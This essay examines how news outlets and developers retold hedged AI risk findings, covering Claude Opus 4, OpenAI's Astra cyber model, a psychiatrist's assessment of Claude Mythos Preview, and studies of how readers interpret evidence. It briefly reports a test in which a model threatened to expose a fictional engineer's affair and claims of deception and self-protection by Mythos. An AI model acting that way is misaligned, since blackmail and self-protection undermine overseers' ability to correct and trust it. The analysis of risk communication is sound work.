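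Some writers kept the hedge in the article but not at the top. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling* has a subheading about "a model it classified as risky", but the text explains that the classification was precautionary. Pastor's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, on the Spanish technology site Xataka, has a headline about blackmail and biological weapons and quotes Kaplan's disclaimer well into the piece. It also presents the ASL-3 safeguards as a response to a test in which the model threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair, when Anthropic had activated them because of its doubts about weapons. Readers would learn that the company had doubts but would be mistaken about what they concerned.

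### GPT-6 Astra and hacking

OpenAI used the same phrase about its model Astra in August 2026, then replaced it with a firm judgement less than four weeks later. Comparing news coverage of the two statements can show whether reporters distinguished the hedge from the judgement.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". In cybersecurity, a model is at the critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human guidance. OpenAI based its announcement on strong results in internal tests over the previous few days and on expert assessments. Readers therefore had more reason to suspect danger than a stock disclaimer would give them, although OpenAI did not estimate how likely the danger was.

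Many of the reports that followed were accurate. The Reuters story *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, carried by Business Standard, has the hedge in both the headline and the first sentence. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) also explained the phrase, saying that OpenAI was no longer confident that the model was below the highest category and had given a warning but no final verdict. This explanation is easier to follow than OpenAI's double negative and doesn't add to the claim.

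SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) turned "cannot rule out" into "may possess". This is a fair translation, but it draws attention to the ability and omits the attempt to rule it out. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted the hedge exactly but then called it "a designation", as if OpenAI had already assigned the model to the critical level. OpenAI did not use that word for Astra's level until September.

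The clearest change was in iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (8 August 2026). The site's own one-sentence summary of the article says that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the threshold, but anyone who read only the headline would think it had. OpenAI's pause on some Astra work was a precaution, like the safeguards on Opus 4, but the headline may have seemed reasonable to its writer because a pause looks like a response to something the company has found.

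Writers can also reverse a hedged finding when they lose track of its negatives. According to Techlusive's *OpenAI warns upcoming Astra AI model could pose a critical cybersecurity threat* (2026), OpenAI "declined to say it can no longer exclude the possibility" of a critical level. Taken literally, this means that OpenAI refused to admit what it had announced. The same article reports that OpenAI had no knowledge of the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, but OpenAI had said only that Astra was not involved.

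Several headlines also replaced "capabilities" with "risk" or "threat". These differ because a model that can break into a bank poses less risk in an isolated laboratory than on the open internet. OpenAI was moving Astra into isolated test environments at the time, which reduced the risk without changing what the model could do.

OpenAI's own wording also changed. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company had earlier assessed that Astra "might reach" a critical level. SiliconANGLE had made much the same change before OpenAI did.

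*Path to Astra* also contained the firm judgement: "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". OpenAI made the change from August clear by mentioning its earlier assessment and saying that it had since run more tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra "meets" the threshold, which was now correct. But a reader who had seen iClarified's headline in August would have found nothing new, because the site had already reported the September conclusion as fact.

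The judgement became firmer still three days later, when ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, published *Preparing for Impact* (2026). Its headline states that OpenAI "confirms" that Astra can find unknown flaws automatically and write code to exploit them. OpenAI had written that it believed this, and that the model could do it "with the right tools and access". The difference may not matter much to a team that has to persuade organisations to prepare, but it would matter to somebody trying to work out how an ordinary user could misuse the model.

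OpenAI did not have the evidence for a firm judgement on 8 August, and more tests could have gone the other way, so the later outcome does not mean iClarified was right all along. Readers also cannot estimate from one such outcome how often "cannot rule out" later becomes "meets". To do that, somebody would have to list every model for which a developer had used the phrase and check what the developer finally concluded.

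### A laboratory trial with novices

The inaccurate retellings of Opus 4 and Astra mostly made the danger sound more certain. Writers are more likely to understate the danger when they retell a null result, because they can easily shorten "we found no significant difference" to "there is no danger".

Anthropic's report on a 2024 pilot study shows how a developer can avoid this. Eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic reported that it saw no evidence that the model had helped, but added that the study was very small and not strong evidence either way. Everyone had done surprisingly well, including those without Claude, so there was little room for the model to improve the results.

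*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger randomised trial, with 153 novices. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the main task, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. If the novices were split as evenly as possible, those rates correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

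With so few successes, the lack of a statistically significant difference is only weak evidence that the models had no effect. Even if they had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about one time in four.

The researchers also estimated that on a typical individual task, where successes were more common, people with a model succeeded 1.4 times as often as people without one, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end, the models would have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed, and at the high end, more than two and a half times as likely.

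A writer could truthfully report either that novices with AI completed the work no more often than those without it, or that the best estimate was a 40 per cent improvement on each task, and these would leave readers with opposite impressions. "AI poses no biological risk" would misstate both results and extend a finding about novices using mid-2025 models to experts and later models. "AI makes novices 40 per cent better at virology" would also be wrong, because the range around the estimate includes zero improvement. The trial is an example of a result that could easily be read as an all-clear, but it isn't evidence that newspapers reported it that way.

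Hong's trial also does not contradict Anthropic's planning trial, in which people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. Anthropic's participants wrote plans over two days, while Hong's had to make procedures work at a laboratory bench. A headline that set 2.53 against Hong's 1.4 would compare scores for written plans with success at an experiment.

### The psychiatrist and Claude Mythos Preview

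In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. An outside psychiatrist had talked with an early version for about 20 hours, using a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and conflicts behind a person's behaviour. The hedge in this case was about what the psychiatrist's conclusions meant.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that a psychiatrist identified curiosity and anxiety as the model's main emotional states, and grief, relief, embarrassment, optimism and exhaustion as secondary ones. The psychiatrist described a personality "consistent with a relatively healthy neurotic organization", with a tendency to worry and monitor itself, and found no severe disturbance.

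Anthropic attached several caveats to these findings. It called the assessment exploratory and said its implications for real-world behaviour were hard to predict because Claude is not human. The psychiatrist used psychodynamic ideas to interpret the conversations, but not as evidence that the processes behind them were the same as in people. Claude kept no memory from one block of sessions to the next and had no life history in the usual sense. In the card's introduction, Anthropic said it remained "deeply uncertain" whether Claude has experiences that matter morally.

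One part of the assessment looks more like a measurement. The psychiatrist wrote prompts designed to provoke defensive reactions, such as denial, and another Claude model scored the responses. It classified 2 per cent of Mythos Preview's responses as defensive, compared with 15 per cent of Opus 4's. Anthropic's account of the assessment doesn't include how often these scores agreed with a clinician's. The fall is large, but it could partly reflect what the scoring model classifies as defensive.

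The headline of AI Fire's newsletter *Anthropic's AI is Anxious & Exhausted* combines one of the two main states listed in the assessment with one of the five secondary ones. Another writer could have chosen "curious and optimistic" from the same list. The newsletter doesn't mention that the assessment was exploratory, and it says the psychiatrist "treated" the model, which implies an illness.

AI Fire also overstated the reassuring findings. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview "appears to be the most psychologically settled model we have trained". The newsletter called it "officially" the most settled model ever trained, which removes the doubt and extends the comparison to other companies' models. The same retelling exaggerated both the model's distress and its stability. AI Fire deserves some credit for asking whether the model really feels these things or is only a good actor, which is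 close to Anthropic's own question.

The newsletter also said that Anthropic had arranged the sessions to prove that the model was ready for the world. Anthropic's stated purpose was to learn about the model's character and potential wellbeing, and the company had decided not to release the model generally. BotSailor's *Does Claude Mythos Feel Desperate?* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, said that Anthropic hired the psychiatrist because the model had shown behaviour that looked like stress, deception and self-protection. Anthropic doesn't make that connection in its account of the assessment.

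The word "desperate" probably comes from a different part of the card, where Anthropic describes measuring patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to emotion words. The pattern for "desperate" grew stronger when the model failed repeatedly at a task. In one case it tried 847 times to get a broken tool to work, and wrote comments in its code such as "This is getting desperate". A blog reader who sees the word alongside the mention of the psychiatrist could easily think a doctor had diagnosed the model with desperation. The question mark in the headline may not prevent that, since people in the innuendo experiments drew conclusions from questions too.

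### Press releases and AI summaries

Researchers have measured similar changes in larger samples, though not for hedged findings about AI. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the journal articles they described and the resulting news stories. Forty per cent of the releases gave more direct advice than the article did, and 33 per cent made stronger claims about cause and effect. Among releases about research on animals or cells, 36 per cent exaggerated what the results meant for people.

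News stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the press release had done so.

| Kind of exaggeration | News stories with it, if the release exaggerated | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 81% | 18% |
| Relevance to people | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, but much of it was already in the university's press releases. The study cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because an exciting finding might tempt a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently. Other researchers have since tested this in trials of more careful press releases.

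The results partly fit the AI cases. Kaplan's remark about COVID came from inside Anthropic, and OpenAI was among those who changed "cannot rule out" to "may". But Anthropic's written announcement was careful, and some writers dropped the hedge anyway. A company that publishes a cautious text and then gives a vivid interview has in effect issued two press releases, and other writers can repeat either one.

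More readers now get their information from summaries written by AI models. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the original, as when "the treatment was effective in these patients" becomes "the treatment is effective". Some of the models did this in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, and asking for accuracy did not solve the problem. The odds of an overgeneralisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Five times the odds is less than five times the rate. If 10 per cent of human summaries overgeneralised, for example, about 36 per cent of the models' summaries would.

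Developers have since replaced those models, and newer ones may do better or worse. Peters and Chin-Yee counted summaries that dropped limits on who or what a finding applies to, not summaries that dropped a "cannot rule out". Their result applies most directly to Hong's trial. A summary that changed "novices using mid-2025 models did not complete the task more often" to "AI does not help novices" would make the kind of error they counted, and would present a weak null result as an assurance that there is no risk.

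### What readers make of it

A headline shows what somebody wrote, but readers may discount it. Coffey comes closest to an observed reader in these cases, because she read the Center for AI Safety's newsletter and published an alarm reading of it. But people who write newsletters about AI risks are not typical of the public. Somebody who took "cannot rule out" as an all-clear would probably have written nothing, so a search for published retellings will turn up more alarm readings than all-clear ones, even if the two are equally common among readers.

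No controlled experiment appears to have tested how lay readers interpret "cannot rule out" in a system card. The nearest research is on certificates for AI systems. *Certified But Imperfect*, for example, covers their effect on trust. But a certificate tells people that a system has met a standard, which a hedged finding doesn't do. Even if people trust certified systems more, they might read the hedge as a warning, as reassurance or as no information at all.

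Measuring only trust is also a mistake, because a reader could trust Anthropic more for admitting its doubt about Opus 4 but also think the model is more dangerous than before. If researchers asked only about trust, this reader would seem reassured.

A better experiment would ask people how likely they think it is that a model could help somebody make a weapon. Different groups would read that the developer could not rule this out, that the model had reached the threshold, that it had not, or that nobody had tested it. The untested version would serve as a baseline, like the version without an expert in Madon's study of jurors, because a neutral reading is hard to recognise without one. Half of each group would also need to read that the developer had added safeguards. The public heard about the hedge and the precaution together in the cases of Opus 4 and Astra, so an alarmed reader could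 have been reacting to either.

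## Wordings and formats that readers understand better

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment, so a developer who wants to word a hedged finding more clearly has to rely on tests of other texts, mainly forensic testimony and medical reports. In some of those tests, researchers checked whether readers drew the right conclusion. In others, they asked readers whether they found a text clear or useful. Readers can badly misjudge how well they have understood a text. In a mock trial by Thompson and Newman, 541 people rated their understanding of the forensic evidence at 6 out of 7 on average, but nearly two thirds of them then accepted at least one of two false statements about what it meant.

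### Numbers and words for the strength of evidence

In the mock trial, prosecutors accused a man named Brian Kelly of sexually assaulting a woman in her home. Participants first read that a laboratory had tested either DNA from a tap or a shoeprint from the bathroom floor, and that the result was inconclusive. At that point, 3.6 per cent would have convicted him. They then had to suppose that the laboratory had found a match, and read an expert's account of its strength in one of three formats.

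| Format | Moderate evidence | Very strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Match frequency | One person (or pair of shoes) in 100 would match | One in a million would match |
| Likelihood ratio | The results are 100 times more likely if the source is Kelly | A million times more likely |
| Verbal scale | "Moderate support" | "Very strong support" |

Thompson and Newman found that participants convicted significantly more often on the stronger DNA evidence only when the expert gave a frequency. They say in their abstract that verdicts responded to the strength of the evidence in every format. That claim fits the participants' estimates of the odds of guilt, but not the analysis of their verdicts.

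About half of the participants marked the chance of guilt on a different scale, a ladder from "impossible" to "certain" where each step changed the odds about tenfold. Very strong evidence moved them up two steps on average, and moderate evidence moved them up one. The format made no significant difference on this scale, so frequencies had no clear advantage.

Two steps is what a likelihood ratio of 100 would justify, which seems far too little for a one-in-a-million match. But an innocent man can also match because the laboratory made a mistake. If nobody planted the evidence, the likelihood ratio of a reported match is roughly

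1 / (chance of a coincidence + chance of a laboratory error)

If the coincidence rate is one in a million and the error rate is one in 100, the ratio is about 100. Participants had themselves estimated the risks of coincidence, error and a frame-up. They gave DNA about as much weight as their own estimates implied, but gave shoeprints too little.

The false statements confused the probability of the results with the probability that the DNA was Kelly's. An expert who gives a likelihood ratio of a million means that the results are a million times more likely if the DNA is Kelly's than if it is a random person's. Many participants thought this meant that the DNA was a million times more likely to be Kelly's than a random person's. But in a country of 300 million people, about 300 would match by chance, so the match alone cannot show that the DNA is his. Among people who had read a likelihood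 ratio, 86 per cent thought at least one such statement was correct, compared with 78 per cent of those who had read a frequency and 26 per cent of those who had read a phrase.

The phrases may not be that much clearer. Both false statements contained numbers, and the verbal group had heard no numbers from the expert, so they could easily tell that he had said neither. A fairer test would have given them a false statement in words, such as "the DNA very probably came from Kelly".

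None of this evidence was weak, but hedged findings often rest on weak evidence. The best comparison for weak evidence is still the one by Martire's group, in which far fewer people mistook the direction of the evidence when they saw a number than when they saw a phrase. An expert who has a number should therefore give it when the evidence is weak, even though many readers will misstate its exact meaning.

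### How often examiners have been right

An expert can also tell jurors how well examiners did on a test where researchers knew the right answers. *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence* (Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen, 2022) compared this with likelihood ratios. In the first experiment, 738 people read about a murder and a fingerprint on the victim's windowsill. Some read a likelihood ratio, which ranged from 5 to more than 500,000. Others read that the print matched the defendant's and that examiners had judged 200 pairs of prints in a test. In the strongest version, the examiners correctly judged 99 of the 100 matching pairs and 99 of the 100 non-matching pairs. In the weakest, they were right half the time.

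In both formats, stronger evidence increased people's belief that the print came from the defendant, but the increase was much steeper when they read the test results. Stronger evidence increased their belief in his guilt only when they read the test results.

This doesn't mean they handled the test results better. The table shows what someone who started from even odds should have believed about the print, assuming the examiners made both kinds of error equally often.

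| Examiners right in the test | Correct belief | Likelihood ratio | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 83% |
| 63% | 63% | 55 | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 550 | 99.8% |
| 88% | 88% | 5,500 | 99.98% |
| 99% | 99% | over 500,000 | almost 100% |

If a perfect reader started from even odds, his estimate would have moved by 49 percentage points across the range of test results, but by only 17 across the range of likelihood ratios. If he started from one chance in 1,000, the likelihood ratios should have moved him from 0.5 per cent to over 99 per cent, and a small rise in his estimate would have been a serious mistake. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the strengths in the two formats are not equivalent. Their experiment is good evidence that people respond to accuracy figures, but weak evidence that these figures work better than likelihood ratios.

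In a second experiment, 499 people read about the same print, and some received both the examiners' accuracy rate and a likelihood ratio. When told that examiners had been right 63 per cent of the time, people put the chance that the print was the defendant's at 63 per cent on average. Adding a likelihood ratio of 5.5 million raised this only to 66 per cent. Largely ignoring the ratio was sensible, because even a huge ratio is weak evidence if the examiner who reports the match is often wrong.

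But some people may have just repeated the accuracy figure, which is the right answer only if the other evidence had left a 50 per cent chance that the print was the defendant's. If that chance had been 10 per cent, a match from examiners who are right 63 per cent of the time would raise it to only 16 per cent. An experiment with a less likely suspect could separate people who understood the figure from people who copied it.

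No examiner in either experiment reported an inconclusive result, but the format suits such a result too. An expert could tell jurors that, in the study by Guyll and his colleagues, examiners gave inconclusive results for 59 of 911 same-gun pairs and 323 of 900 different-gun pairs. A juror could see from those figures that an inconclusive result favours the defendant, without knowing what a likelihood ratio is. The juror would still have to combine that result with the rest of the case.

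### Summaries of medical results

Many people who write medical reviews use GRADE, a system for rating how certain the evidence about a treatment is, which comes with standard sentences for reporting results. If certainty is high, reviewers write that the treatment "reduces" deaths. If it is moderate, they write that it "probably reduces" them, and if it is low, that it "may reduce" them. If certainty is very low, they write that the evidence is very uncertain.

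Standard sentences stop reviewers from using "may" for different levels of certainty, but readers can still interpret the word differently. In the survey by Mityul and colleagues about cancer on scans, radiologists distinguished "may represent" from "suspicious for", but patients barely did. A reader could also take "may reduce deaths" to mean that the treatment works a little, when the reviewers meant they were unsure whether it works. Giving the estimated effect and the certainty in separate sentences would make that mistake less likely.

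RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes a different remedy, tested at the University of California, San Francisco, in which an AI model rewrites the radiologist's report. The researchers had ChatGPT simplify three real reports from lung cancer screening: one negative for cancer, one mixed and one highly suspicious. A radiologist checked each simpler version for accuracy. The study's 1,815 volunteers read each original followed by its simpler version and answered questions about both in July 2025. They reported better understanding and less anxiety after the simpler version, and were more willing to wait for an appointment instead of phoning the doctor the same day.

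The volunteers judged their own understanding, and the Kelly trial suggests that such judgments are a poor guide to what readers actually understand. The volunteers also always read the simpler version second, when they already knew something about the scan, so the order alone could have produced some of the improvement. The researchers could have avoided both problems by giving each volunteer only one version and asking what the report said about cancer.

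Lower anxiety is welcome after a negative scan, but a patient who feels calm after a highly suspicious one may have misread the report as an all-clear. A hospital that used AI to summarise thousands of reports might not have a radiologist check each one, so patients could receive summaries that omit qualifiers, a problem researchers have found in other AI summaries.

### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

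For AI evaluations, most proposals so far concern what developers should disclose. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society, and drew up a checklist for reporting how models perform on chemical and biological benchmarks. Several items are directly relevant to "cannot rule out" findings. A developer should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what evidence would have disproved its overall conclusion, and whether there was notable disagreement about what the results meant. It should also disclose how much time its staff had to interpret the results before release. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, an independent body can examine it and confirm in the report that it has done so.

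The checklist covers only how well a test is reported, so a developer could meet every item while describing a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for developers and outside reviewers. Their consultation could show that experts approve of the items, but not that a member of the public would understand the resulting report.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. None met the other seven. Individual tests met fewer criteria, with Anthropic's best-reported test at least partly meeting 11 of 23 and Google's five of 19. All three researchers had helped to write the standard, and the companies had published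 their reports before it existed. But the researchers had picked reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so other developers would probably have done no better.

Some of the missing details could change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on an easier version of a virology test, in which the model picks a single answer. This suggests no progress, but when the test's creators used a harder version, published after OpenAI's report, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. After Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three.

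None of the three companies described concretely what results would have overturned its conclusion, and Mowshowitz complained that a later card had the same omission. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how it would interpret a mix of high and low scores. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers announce beforehand an example set of results that would indicate a much higher risk, while remaining free to revise their view. This would preserve the flexibility developers want and still show readers that the conclusion could have been different.

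Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, tried to make gaps in test reporting visible to people who would never read a checklist. Their online tool collects test results for 5,816 models and shows them in two modes. Research mode lists the settings that the tester did not report, for specialists. In summary mode, the default, meant for regulators and other non-technical readers, the same gap appears as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Each benchmark's summary also has a fixed place for its main caveat.

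Readers need such caveats because 98 per cent of the scores in the collection each come from only one party, often with no independent check. Several organisations reported a score on the same measure in 181 cases, and in about half of those the scores differed by more than the tool's 5 per cent threshold.

The evidence for the cards so far comes from interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, whose feedback to Reuel and colleagues was generally positive. One thought the cards were better than any other way of reviewing results, and another praised the time they saved. Their usability has not yet been tested systematically, so nobody knows whether an official who reads that the prompting "is not documented" will distrust the score, ignore the warning or suspect the developer of hiding something.

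In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) went beyond measuring approval by asking 235 people to write an email for or against a proposed AI system, using either a full report on its risks and benefits or a short card. The sample included AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public, and all three groups worked faster and wrote better emails with the card. People evidently could find and use the information, but someone who writes a good email can still misread a hedge. They might, for example, argue that a system is safe because the card listed no proven harm. To detect such misreadings, the researchers would need to include an unresolved risk on the card and check how the emails described it.

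### Whether plain uncertainty costs trust

Developers and officials may worry that the public will trust them less if they state their doubts plainly. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested how warnings affect trust in chatbots that give health advice. All 500 American participants looked at the same five conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. The other four groups first read cards that each described a risk and gave an example of a bad reply. Some groups' cards were specific to health, and some also explained how chatbots produce such errors.

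People who read the cards trusted chatbots less (2.73 on a five-point scale) than people who got the one-line disclaimer (3.13). Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones, while explaining the causes of errors made no significant difference. The fuller warning was meant to lower trust, because many people overestimate how accurate chatbots are.

The experiment does not show that people ended up with the right amount of trust, because Zhou and colleagues did not measure comprehension or whether participants could tell a good answer from a bad one. The cards did not make people feel more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions. In exploratory analyses, confidence was higher after the cards among people who knew more about AI and lower among people who don't enjoy analytical thinking. Neither change is necessarily good or bad, because someone who realises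 they can't judge medical advice ought to feel less confident.

Some results suggest that readers applied the warnings selectively. After reading the cards, people were more inclined to use ordinary web searches for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment. They still preferred a chatbot for company when lonely, where a factual error may matter less. But the groups with cards also spent more time on the risks and saw examples of bad replies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of clearer wording from the effect of vivid examples. Every group saw a disclaimer, so the experiment also can't show whether the usual one has any effect.

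These results are about trust in chatbots, but the worry is about trust in the person who gives the warning, and one can rise while the other falls. Raising trust is a poor goal in any case. Bogucka and colleagues cite a study in which non-experts found a short description of an AI model easier to understand than a long one, but thought the AI slightly less trustworthy. A developer who chose between the two by trust alone would publish the long one, which people understood less well. Zhou and colleagues also cite research in which certificates made people trust an AI system more before they used it but made them less vigilant.

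### Plain sentences that are false

Another objection is that writers who simplify a hedge tend to make it firmer. In August 2026, "Astra has reached the critical level" was easier to read than "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", but OpenAI had not yet reached that conclusion. Simple words can also sound cautious without making people more cautious, as judges found when they limited firearms examiners to saying "consistent with".

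A hedged finding can be worded plainly without sounding more certain. "We do not know whether the model is over the threshold" avoids the double negative in "cannot rule out" and claims no more, but it also tells readers no more. They need the developer's estimate, or at least which way the evidence leans.

Numbers can also mislead if they cover only some of the possible errors. In the Kelly trial, the expert admitted under cross-examination that his figures covered only the chance of a coincidence, not a laboratory error or planted evidence. Participants who had heard the stronger figures still thought that error and planting were less likely. Thompson and Newman suspect that people assumed the testimony included these other risks. Similarly, a developer that reports a failure rate below 1 per cent on single questions may reassure readers about long conversations, which it never tested.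 The limits of a number therefore belong in the same sentence as the number, though the trial suggests that even an explicit limit may not always work.

### A "cannot rule out" sentence rewritten

Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that it "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks". The version below separates the four things that readers of that sentence need. It uses Anthropic's published results and a range for the planning trial calculated from the published margins of error.

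| Part | Rewritten statement |
|---|---|
| Result | Our tests gave mixed results. People who used the model scored 63 per cent for their plans to make a biological weapon, and people who used only the internet scored 25 per cent. All of the plans had critical errors. On two virology tasks, where we treat a score above 80 per cent as a warning, the model scored 83 and 72. It did better than experts on 52 per cent of questions about weapons, where our warning level is also 80. |
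| Detection probability | We do not know how often these tests would catch a model that is over our danger threshold. The planning trial had only eight to ten people in each group, so the model's true effect could be to multiply scores by anything from 1.3 to 6.3. |
| Judgement | We have not determined whether this model could significantly help a person with basic technical training to make and use such a weapon. |
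| Decision | We are adding stronger safeguards because our policy requires them when we are unsure. We would add them even if we thought the model was probably below the threshold. |

This rewrite is an illustration that nobody has tested on readers. It describes the detection probability as unknown because, as Kaur observed, developers almost never report that figure. It gives no probability for the judgement because Anthropic did not publish one. A company that has either number should add it.

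The rewrite is also much longer than the original, so reporters would cut it, and they could still quote only the frightening results or only the reassuring ones. A reporter with room for two sentences would do better to quote the judgement and the first sentence of the decision, which keep the doubt and the reason for the safeguards. Anthropic's staff would need to use the same two sentences in interviews.
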